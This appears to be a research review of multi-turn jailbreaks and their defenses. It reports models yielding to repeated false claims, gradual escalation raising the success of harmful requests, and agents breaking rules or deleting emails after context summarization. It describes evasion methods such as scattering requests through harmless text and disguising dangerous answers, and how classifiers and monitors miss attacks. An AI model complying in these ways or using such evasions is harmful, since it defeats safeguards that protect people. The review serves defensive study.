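Shnaidman tested seven small open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic subjects. For each question, the user argued for the same wrong answer three times, first tentatively, then more confidently, and finally with certainty. Shnaidman then tried one of several recovery methods and asked the model the question again.

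The main measure is the *hysteresis gap*, named after the physical term for an effect that outlasts its cause:

gap = (probability of the user's wrong answer after the recovery attempt) − (probability of the same answer with no pressure at all).

On MMLU-Pro, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.09 without pressure and 0.92 after pressure. When the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure, the probability fell only to 0.75, which is still 0.66 higher than without pressure.

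A pair counts as recovered only if the average gap is within 0.025 of zero. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and two measures of the model's confidence must also stay close to the values they have without pressure.

| Recovery attempt | What remains of the history | Pairs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The user takes back the wrong claim | Everything | 2 of 14 |
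| A developer's instruction says to ignore unsupported claims | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The user asks the model to verify its answer first | Everything | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | A note that the speakers discussed some options | 11 of 14 |
| A rebuilt statement of the task replaces the history | A note that it excludes the user's claims | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 of 14 |

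These counts understate how well verbal resets sometimes work. On TruthfulQA, pressure raised the probability of the wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5 7B, and an ordinary reset brought it back to 0.11. The pair still counted as a failure because accuracy remained more than three percentage points lower, and the limit was one point. But for Mistral on MMLU-Pro, the same reset removed only a fifth of the effect.

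The differences between 11, 12 and 14 are weak evidence about leftover pressure. Shnaidman wrote the neutral summary in advance, and neither it nor the rebuilt task singles out the wrong answer the user had favored. The model therefore couldn't know which answer that was, so any pair that failed must have failed because the new wording itself changed the answers. Both methods in effect delete the history and add a short note. A summary written by a model might repeat the wrong answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

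For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman also removed the pressure turn by turn, starting with the latest and strongest.

| Pressure that remains | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Tentative, confident and certain | 0.462 |
| Tentative and confident | 0.408 |
| Tentative only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

The gap shrank at every step in all five pairs, but 60% of it remained when only a single tentative suggestion was left. If each extra turn adds less than the one before, whichever turn remains will seem the most powerful, so this result doesn't show that tentative pressure works better than strong pressure. Keeping only the strongest turn would have tested that.

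In another condition, the model kept the whole history but also received trusted evidence for the correct answer. Accuracy across the 14 pairs was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, the evidence came from the tests' reference answers, and the models scored higher with it than they had without pressure. Good evidence can evidently outweigh a misleading history, but a real system would first have to find that evidence.

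### How far the result carries over to refusal

A general instruction to ignore the conversation would probably be a weak defense against escalation too, because the text that changed the model's behavior is still in its context. More specific instructions, such as the warning and the order to decline that Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave their agents, may work better.

The pressure turns contain the wrong answer, so a model can fail by repeating what it has just read, whereas the early turns of an escalation often contain nothing harmful to repeat. Shnaidman's control experiments suggest that this difference matters. A neutral history of the same length left no gap, but a single remark that some people mention the wrong answer left a gap of 0.165, more than half of the 0.303 that remained after three turns of pressure. When the remark called the answer unsupported or incorrect, the gap was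 0.072.

Pressure is also easy to locate, since the user names the wrong answer each time. But the early turns of an escalation may be ordinary questions, so a system designed to remove only misleading turns would be unable to identify which ones to remove.

### Refusal with and without the history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured how conversation history affects refusal. They wrote 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each has five scripted user messages that start with general questions and end with a request the model should refuse. They sent each final request to seven models twice, once at the end of the conversation and once alone. The table gives the attack success rates.

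| Model | Illegal, with history | Illegal, without | Offensive, with history | Offensive, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

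This is a fairer test of truncation than most, because the final request states its subject and makes sense without the history. The attacker also followed a fixed script, so it couldn't learn from the replies. For requests about illegal activities, the history raised the attack success rate by about 32 percentage points on GPT-4o and 33 on GPT-4o Mini, but by less than 3 on GPT-5 Nano.

Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all the attacks, with or without the history. In several cases, Google's safety filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything, and Kumarappan and Mujoo counted these as refusals. The result may therefore be due as much to the filter as to the model.

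The offensive-content results are harder to interpret. Attacks on most of the GPT models had high success rates even without the history, and including it lowered the rate by 8 points on GPT-4o and 11 on GPT-5 Mini. The judge was told to count any reply formatted as an article as a success, which could include articles with disclaimers, although the researchers saw no sign that this changed the overall trends.

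Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defense called *pretext stripping*, in which a safety system judges the final request without its history before the model replies, but they do not test it. The abstract of their companion paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Contextual Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, also proposes it but gives no result for it.

Their figures do give an upper bound on how many of these attacks would succeed if the system blocked a reply whenever the model would refuse the final request alone. An attack would then succeed only if the model answered the request both alone and in the conversation, so the success rate can't exceed the lower of the rates in those two conditions. For illegal activities, the upper bound is 0.7% on GPT-4o Mini, 27.4% on GPT-4o and 28.9% on GPT-5. For offensive content on GPT-4o Mini, it is 88%, so the defense might achieve very little.

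Despite its name, pretext stripping doesn't remove every pretext. It deletes the conversation history, but the final request in these scenarios often contains its own innocent-sounding reason for asking. The ceiling applies only to requests that make sense alone. If an escalation ends with a message that just tells the model to continue, checking that message alone won't reveal anything wrong. The study included no harmless conversations, so it didn't measure how often the defense would block honest users whose requests look bad without their earlier explanation.

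### Keeping only the latest turns

A *sliding window* keeps a fixed number of recent turns and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Shnaidman's turn-by-turn experiment doesn't test this, because it removed the latest turns first.

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept an attack's final request fixed and shortened the history before it. Shortening the history reduced compliance, but keeping the last two parts produced less compliance than keeping only the last part, so a longer window isn't always worse for safety. A short window can also leave an attack intact, since Wei and colleagues found that two or three of an attack's five messages were often enough for it to work.

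*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) suggests letting sensitive context expire after a few turns, so that a persistent attacker has to start over. It concedes that an attacker could supply the missing context again and that a long memory helps defenders look for slow attacks.

A sliding window can also limit a detector's input without changing the chat model's input. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* did worse as the window grew from one user message to seven, both on attacks written by people and on successful Crescendo attacks. The Crescendo attacks had a median of three user messages, so extending the window beyond three usually added nothing. These results don't show whether the chat model would refuse with less history.

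### When a model writes the summary

A model usually writes the summary that replaces a long history and may leave out something important. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule during a conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule while it was still in the history. After a summary replaced the history, the models broke it in 30% of runs.

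The summary seems to cause most of the rule-breaking. In one experiment, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs after Chen removed it from a summary by hand, and in none after Chen put it back.

This danger is much smaller for refusals that come from training. Summarizing raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules but by only 6 for things that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Training stores these refusals in the model's weights, which summarizing doesn't change, though a summary can still omit the facts that would have led the model to refuse.

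A summary can also change what the task seems to be. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary dropped a user's condition and described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval. On one test set, the summaries kept at most 28.6% of such conditions. In an escalation, a summary that drops the cover story might restore refusal, but one that keeps the cover story and drops the signs of harm would make the final request look more innocent.

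Replacing the conversation history with a compressed version may weaken refusal even if the meaning is preserved. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, converted entire harmful requests into lists of numbers that a model reads in place of words. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of the original requests but only 37% of the converted ones. On two other models, the conversion also weakened the internal signal associated with refusal. These were single requests rather than conversations, and a summary in ordinary words may not have the same effect.

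### What honest users lose

Truncating the history harms answers in ordinary conversations less than one might expect. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave four models real conversations with parts of the history missing, and had a judge compare the answers with those the models gave with the full history. Keeping only the previous turn often worked as well as keeping the full history, as did keeping all the user's messages and shortening each reply to one sentence. Each method used about an eighth of the text. Deleting the whole history made the answers clearly worse, although 36.4% of users' messages in these conversations needed no history.

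Less history sometimes helped, because the models had been carrying over errors from their own earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting from the old method.

The least disruptive way to truncate the history may also protect least. Keeping only the previous turn preserves most of what honest users need, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that adding just that turn usually made their probe score a harmful answer as much more benign. Shortening the model's replies disrupts honest use about as little, and it leaves the user's account of the task in place.

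Some harm is visible only in the full history. Suppose a user says early on that they want revenge on a neighbor, and ten turns later asks which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. The full history gives a model good reason to refuse, but the last few turns contain only a question that many pet owners ask, so truncation would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest judging the final request both with and without its history, which could catch this case as well as a misleading build-up. But a system that refuses whenever either check finds harm will also refuse harmless requests that either check wrongly flags.

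### What this implies for the four accounts

The illegal-activity results are hard to explain if the model's only failure is not recognizing intent spread across several messages. The final requests were openly harmful, and GPT-4o Mini refused nearly all of them when they were sent alone. If it had judged each message separately, it would have refused them in the conversation too. That failure could still explain escalations in which every message seems harmless on its own, since these scenarios barely test for it.

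The skeptic's view holds much better for some models than for others. For illegal activities, removing the history cut the attacks' success rate by 98% on GPT-4o Mini, 54% on GPT-4o, 34% on GPT-5 and 18% on GPT-5 Nano. The wording of the final request therefore explains most of the attacks' success on GPT-5 Nano but almost none on GPT-4o Mini. Neither retries nor feedback can account for the drop on GPT-4o Mini, because the messages were the same every time.

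Framing explains the GPT-4o Mini result most easily. The model almost always refused the final request when its only support was the reason given in the same message, but often complied after several turns on the same subject had made that reason more believable. Shnaidman's controls also suggest that framing matters, since a wrong answer had less influence when the text presented it as wrong. But those controls concern facts, and neither study examined how the models interpreted the requests.

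Persona drift fits the illegal-activity scenarios less well because their early messages are factual questions, the kind that kept models close to the assistant persona in experiments by Lu and colleagues. The drop in success on offensive content is also hard to explain if each reply makes the model less likely to refuse, unless the models criticized the offensive views in their early replies and then stayed consistent. Ding and colleagues found that compaction did not reliably reset persona drift, which is another reason to doubt that the model's own earlier replies keep a drifted persona in place.

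A more direct test would combine two of these studies. An experimenter could take the illegal-activity scenarios, keep every user message, and shorten each of the model's earlier replies to one neutral sentence, much as Huang and colleagues did with ordinary conversations. If GPT-4o Mini then refused again, its own replies would account for most of the effect, as the persona view predicts. If it still complied a third of the time, the user's messages alone would be enough, and framing would be the better explanation.

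## Do classifiers that read the whole conversation catch what single-message filters miss?

An operator can have a separate classifier read the history instead of removing it. Classifiers trained on multi-turn attacks catch many escalations that general-purpose safety filters miss. Few papers test the same classifier with and without the history, so it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from reading it.

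### How the classifiers read a conversation

The simplest design gives a safety model the entire transcript at once. Meta's Llama Guard 3 originally scored individual messages. Miah and colleagues instead gave it the full conversation after every reply and told it to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm. A stock refusal replaces each flagged reply.

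Reading the whole conversation at once takes a lot of computation when the conversation is long, because a standard transformer compares every token with every other token. Twenty-four messages of 256 tokens make 6,144 tokens, or about 38 million pairs in each layer. Processing each message separately requires only about 1.6 million.

The security company Zscaler uses this less computationally demanding approach in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. One network converts each of the latest 24 messages into a list of numbers that summarizes it. A second network compares these summaries, which can reveal patterns such as a return to a subject the model had refused to discuss. The second network can also draw on the individual words of any message.

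Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, avoid rereading old messages altogether. Their detector stores a *recurrent state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every turn:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ · *u*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old state, *u*ₜ is a proposed new state based on the latest message and the old state, and *z*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1. If *z*ₜ is 0.25, three quarters of the old state carries over. This state can move back when a conversation becomes harmless, whereas the combined risk in the toy model could only rise.

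In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far together with the reply the chat model is about to send. They argue that the user's messages alone aren't enough to decide whether to block, because the same questions may be safe if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing details.

### High scores on familiar attacks

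Papers on detectors often report an F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks, with *recall*, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The *DeepContext* test set has 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, and Zscaler's has 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless ones. The false-positive rates in the first three rows below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

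| Test set | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepContext* | DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 0.84 |
| *DeepContext* | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 0.67 |
| *DeepContext* | Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 0.51 |
| Zscaler | Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Zscaler | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.87 |

F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test. About 42% of Zscaler's test conversations are attacks, and its detector is correct on 96% of the conversations it flags. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught.

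Both detectors also had an advantage because their training and test data were similar. Albrethsen and colleagues trained and tested theirs on different conversations from some of the same collections, including XGuard, whose attacks come from an automated generator. Zscaler drew harmless conversations for training and testing from the same four public collections, and used the same types of synthetic attacks in both, such as gradual escalation and a single harmful request late in a harmless conversation. Zscaler removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing user message with the training data, but that doesn't remove a generator's stylistic patterns. Neither team trained the competing models on these collections.

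The recurrent state may explain only part of DeepContext's lead. DeepContext also led on single-message attacks, where there is no history to remember, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the next best detector, so it evidently classifies individual messages well. The paper reports no test of a version without the recurrent state. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns against four, so the detector could have gained something just from counting turns. In the Crescendo experiments by Ozmen and Majumdar, length alone accounted for nearly all of a classifier's apparent success.

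Results also vary widely between test sets. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that existing guard models had an AUROC of nearly 100% on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 fell to 69.5%, while the open safety model Qwen3Guard stayed at 99.7%. The paper's own detector, trained only on synthetic data, scored 91.9%. Yet Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of the attacks in the *DeepContext* test. Part of the gap may come from Qwen3Guard's threshold for labeling content unsafe, which affects recall but not AUROC.

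### Blocking at the right turn

A detector that scores finished conversations can get full marks even if the harmful answer appeared several turns before the end. A monitor in use has to decide while the conversation is still going on. Shen and colleagues therefore define the *closure turn* as the first turn at which delivering the reply would complete the information needed for harm:

*c* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1.

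Here *g* is the harmful goal, and *x*ₜ consists of the earlier turns, the latest user message and the proposed reply. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could use the information in *x*ₜ to achieve *g*. A harmless conversation has no closure turn. The monitor doesn't receive *g*, so it has to infer from the conversation whether to block.

This is a stopping problem, in which the monitor either lets each reply through or blocks it and ends the conversation. Blocking at the closure turn, *c*, prevents the harm without refusing anything earlier than necessary, while blocking later does not prevent it. Blocking earlier also prevents the harm, but an honest user could have asked the same questions up to that point, so an early block gets only partial credit. In the linear version of the scoring, a block at turn *b* scores *b*/*c*, so a block at turn 2 gets half credit if *c* is 4. The training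 rewards likewise penalize missed attacks, early blocks and any block in a harmless conversation.

To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset from 200 harmful and 200 harmless goals in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each goal, an automated agent chose its questions based on the target model's replies and abandoned unproductive lines of questioning. The researchers kept 20 dialogues per goal, giving 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The harmless goals share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so a monitor can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

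A judge model marked the closure turns during the search. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rechecked them and confirmed that the information was still insufficient one turn earlier. No goal appears in both the training and test data, but the same attack method produced both, so the monitor may have learned patterns of that method, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers first trained it to copy the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning to improve its timing. They compared it with guard models and prompted versions of GPT-5.2 on the test dialogues.

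| Monitor | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: never blocked | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on one label per dialogue | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, full dialogue and reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
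| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Reading the full dialogue isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.2 read it and blocked 21% of the harmful dialogues and 17% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. TurnGate blocked 82% of the harmful dialogues and about the same share of harmless ones as GPT-5.2. Training with a single label for each dialogue caught even more attacks but blocked 39% of the harmless dialogues. Labels that mark the closure turn seem to train the model to hold off on blocking until that turn.

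TurnGate still blocks one in six harmless dialogues. These dialogues were designed to be difficult, so the figure would be lower in ordinary use, but they resemble the conversations of people who study chemistry or computer security. In one harmless example, a user asks about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking over three turns. TurnGate allowed all three, while three other monitors each blocked a different turn.

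The classifier also performed worse on a subject it wasn't trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41% of harmful dialogues and blocked 26% of harmless ones. When it was trained on chemistry instead, it missed 12% and blocked 3%. On cybersecurity, it missed 21% of harmful dialogues when trained on that subject and 50% when trained on chemistry. Its success probably depends partly on recognizing each field's vocabulary or typical lines of questioning.

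In another test, the attacker could respond to TurnGate's blocks by going back and trying other questions. The attack success rate was 26% after one round and just under 68% after five. Five independent rounds with a 26% chance each would produce at least one success 78% of the time, so repeated attempts could account for most of the increase. TurnGate did better than the other defenses, but a persistent attacker still usually got past it.

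The paper doesn't test a version of TurnGate that reads only the latest exchange. In one of its examples, a user asks two general questions about the security of cryptocurrency transactions and then asks how to apply the answers to a phishing website. The harmful purpose is explicit in the last message, so a filter could in principle catch it without reading the earlier ones. We can't tell how many of the other dialogues are like this.

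### Do decisions need rewards from later turns?

During reinforcement learning, TurnGate's decision at one turn receives credit or blame for rewards at all later turns. Wei and colleagues tested whether this matters by limiting how far ahead the training looks:

learning signal at turn *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + ⋯ + *r*ᵢ₊ₖ

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for the decision at turn *i*. If *K* is 0, only that reward counts. If *K* is 2, the rewards from the next two turns count as well. All versions started from the same partly trained model and used the same data.

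Longer windows made almost no difference once Wei and colleagues chose a blocking threshold for each version on separate validation data. They had generally seemed to help when every version used the original threshold of 0.5, but the versions produced scores on different scales. With the chosen thresholds, the F1 score, which here combines the share of harmless dialogues left alone with the credit for timely blocks, was 0.661 with only the current reward and 0.664 with all later rewards. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 81.0% and 80.9% respectively. Each version had only one training run, so differences this small mean little.

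Every version read the full dialogue before each decision, and the experiment changed only which rewards shaped the training, so the result doesn't show that the history is unnecessary. The labels also partly explain the result. A judge model had already identified the closure turn, so the reward at each turn reflects whether blocking there was right, and rewards from later turns add little. If the training data showed only whether an attack eventually succeeded, later rewards might matter much more.

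### The same classifier with and without history

Albrethsen and colleagues gave four general-purpose models and guard models either the whole conversation or only its last five turns.

| Model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the classifiers did better with more history. Zscaler's comparisons also showed little benefit. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36% of attacks when it read the last four messages and 37% when it judged the full conversation from three angles and took the majority verdict. The false-positive rates were almost equal, but the instructions differed, so the comparison is less exact.

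The recent turns may contain most of the evidence. Ozmen and Majumdar cut turns from the end of conversations instead of the beginning and tested whether Llama Guard 4 could identify the successful attacks. It flagged 24% of them from the first six turns but only 4% from the first two. A filter that reads only the last few turns may therefore miss little, because the opening turns contain little to flag.

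Short pieces of text were often enough to detect an attack in the *DeepContext* test too. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier that can't take in long conversations, caught 60% of the attacks and did better than guard models many times its size. Many multi-turn attacks evidently contain at least one stretch that looks suspicious by itself.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reading earlier messages helps. Its detector compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples. When the detector read all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest, its accuracy rose from 77% to 89%, and the share of harmless conversations it flagged fell from 51% to 22%.

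However, unlike escalation, these attacks replace words with code words and spread the instructions over several messages, so a single message may be unintelligible without the others. The researchers also set the threshold using complete prompts, which are much more like the accumulated messages than like a single fragment. A threshold chosen for single messages might have reduced the false alarms.

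Training can help a classifier use a long conversation. In one experiment, Zscaler replaced the network that relates messages to each other with a simple average of their summaries. The share of attacks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and false positives rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Both versions had access to the same messages, so the difference came from how they combined them. *Defensive M2S* shows that a trained classifier may not need most of the words. Its best version caught 93.8% of attacks after shrinking the average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173. The catch rate doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags harmless conversations.

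The comparisons in which more history didn't help are consistent with Sheta and colleagues' gradient results. As with the Microsoft probe, the cause could be the length of the input or the framing supplied by earlier turns. None of these papers includes a control with an unrelated harmless conversation, which would help separate the two.

### Classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic's work on classifiers for Claude gives a better idea of the practical drawbacks of this kind of defense. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the tests include many kinds of jailbreak besides escalation.

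*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around an earlier version of the defense, which had one classifier for the user's input and another that saw only Claude's output. Attackers scattered a harmful request through a large harmless text, such as a program, and had the model reassemble it. They also had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavorings. The answer then looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the user's request.

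The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which judges each part of the reply in the context of the conversation while Claude is still writing it. They paid people to look for attacks that worked on most of eight dangerous questions. These testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

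The rate fell by more than half, but that drop is based on very few cases. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would have happened by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. The disguised answers, which an output classifier could not interpret, are at least as strong a reason to judge replies in context.

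Running a large classifier on every exchange increased compute use by half. Cunningham and colleagues then added a screening stage that uses little compute, and finally a probe that reads Claude's activations. In the last version, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and blocking depends on the two scores combined.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
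|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it would have refused 0.050% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first classifiers it published, an 87% drop. The drop from the earlier system in the table, which had a rate of 0.073%, is much smaller.

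A refusal rate of 0.05% can't be compared directly with the 16.6% for TurnGate, because most people who talk to Claude never mention anything close to a chemical weapon, so nearly all traffic is easy to classify. A chemist could see far more refusals than the average user. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The comparison also concerns the link between input and output, not how many earlier turns the classifier needs. A classifier that saw only the latest message and the reply might catch some disguised answers just as well. Long conversations remain difficult for probes in particular. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that training on long inputs raised training costs more than tenfold, and that its methods don't fully solve the problem of multi-turn conversations.

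### What a separate reader can tell us about the cause

If a trained classifier catches escalations, the transcript must contain enough information to recognize them, but this doesn't explain why the chat model went along. The classifier has no assistant persona to lose, its only task is to find attacks, and it has usually been trained on thousands of examples. We would therefore expect it to succeed whether the chat model lost its persona, failed to add up the user's intent across messages, or had training that neglected multi-turn conversations.

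The untrained monitor's failure is more informative. Shen and colleagues created their dialogues by attacking GPT-5.2, then had GPT-5.2 judge them. As a judge, the model didn't have to answer the user or stay consistent with its own earlier replies, yet it missed 79% of the attacks. If persona drift were the main reason these attacks work, the model should have recognized many more of them when it was only judging. However, the dataset contains only attacks that had already succeeded, so it overrepresents whatever this model finds difficult. It also consists of scattered technical questions, so the result may not apply to escalation through fiction or intimacy.

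GPT-5.2 caught 59% of attacks when it read only the user's messages, compared with 21% when it read the full dialogue. But its instructions also changed, from judging whether the latest exchange was harmful to judging whether the whole series of requests was leading towards a harmful goal. The improvement could mean that the model doesn't track intent across messages unless instructed to, or that its own harmless-sounding replies made the attacks harder to detect. It also blocked twice as many harmless dialogues when it read only the user's messages, so some of the gain came from blocking more readily. Asking about the overall goal while showing the full dialogue would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the replies.

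Anthropic's probe offers evidence that a model can detect danger and still fail to refuse. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe, which reads Claude's activations, did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The activations therefore contained much of the information needed to block the harmful replies. But the probe kept reading while Claude wrote, so some of that information may have appeared only after Claude began the harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report results for escalations separately, and single-message jailbreaks may avoid refusal for different reasons than escalations do.

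## Does stating the user's intent before answering help?

Intent summarization keeps the conversation history, whereas Shnaidman replaced it with neutral summaries. The model or a helper states the user's intent, and that statement then guides the reply or determines whether it is blocked.

If escalation works only because models lose track of the user's purpose, a correct statement of that purpose should be nearly enough to stop it. If the earlier turns make the final request look harmless, a model that has read them should make the same mistake when it states the user's purpose.

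### Forerunners for single messages

In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) had the model answer in two steps. It first stated the essential intention behind the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. They then instructed it to reply with that intention in mind and follow safety policy. On five weakly protected models, this cut the average attack success rate from 72.7% to 3.8%.

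The content of the statement contributed little. When the researchers replaced every stated intention with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, attacks from one collection still succeeded less than 10% of the time. Many of these attacks tell the model to play a role, so the two-step task may have returned the model to its assistant persona regardless of what the statement contained. The safety instructions also stayed in the model's context, but they are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because on Vicuna-13B, attacks from the same collection succeeded 52.5% of the time against a simple safety reminder and 0.9% against the full method.

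Stating the user's intent correctly also didn't guarantee a refusal. Several models recognized the intent behind nearly every attack in another collection, but MPT-30B then gave harmful replies 19.3% of the time, while Vicuna-7B did so 0.3% of the time.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tests a defense in which a model infers the user's request from the reply alone, choosing the most harmful possibility if several fit. The chat model then receives only the inferred request, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. On Vicuna-13B, this cut the success rate of an automated rewriting attack from 92% to 6%, or to 44% when the attacker could adapt to the defense. A wrong inference can make the system refuse harmless requests, so it ignores an inferred request if the original reply would be an unlikely response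 to it.

The chat model thus refused plain versions of requests that it had just answered when they were disguised. This fits the framing view, but the persona view predicts the same result, because a plain request also leaves out any role-play.

### Inferring intent from the request and the reply

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, combined the two directions in a defense called BIID. It handles each turn in three steps:

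1. A model reads the user's latest request, writes down the likely intent and decides whether to refuse.
2. If the request passes, the chat model answers it with the full conversation history.
3. A model reads the reply, infers what intent could have led to it and again decides whether to refuse.

Either decision can stop the exchange. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. ActorAttack and Crescendo are automated escalation attacks, and the last row covers multi-turn attacks written by people.

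| Attack | No defense | Best of seven other defenses | BIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, JailBreakBench goals | 23.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| ActorAttack, JailBreakBench goals | 47.0% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench goals | 22.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| ActorAttack, HarmBench goals | 37.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Written by people | 57.9% | 14.1% | 1.4% |

The results were similar on larger and newer models. The success rate of attacks written by people fell from 42.7% to 0% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 53.4% to 0.7% on Qwen3 8B.

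Tong and colleagues present BIID as a way to follow a user's intent through a conversation, but in their equations only the chat model receives the history. The forward step receives one request and the backward step receives one reply, so neither can combine evidence of intent across turns. The forward step still caught most ActorAttack attempts, which means that a single message was usually enough to identify the attack. Wei and colleagues likewise found that many successful attacks still worked without their early messages.

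Role-play prompts mostly got past the forward step, but the backward step caught them from the reply. Many Crescendo attempts passed both steps, but the replies were safe. This is consistent with more than three quarters of the Crescendo attempts on this model failing even without a defense.

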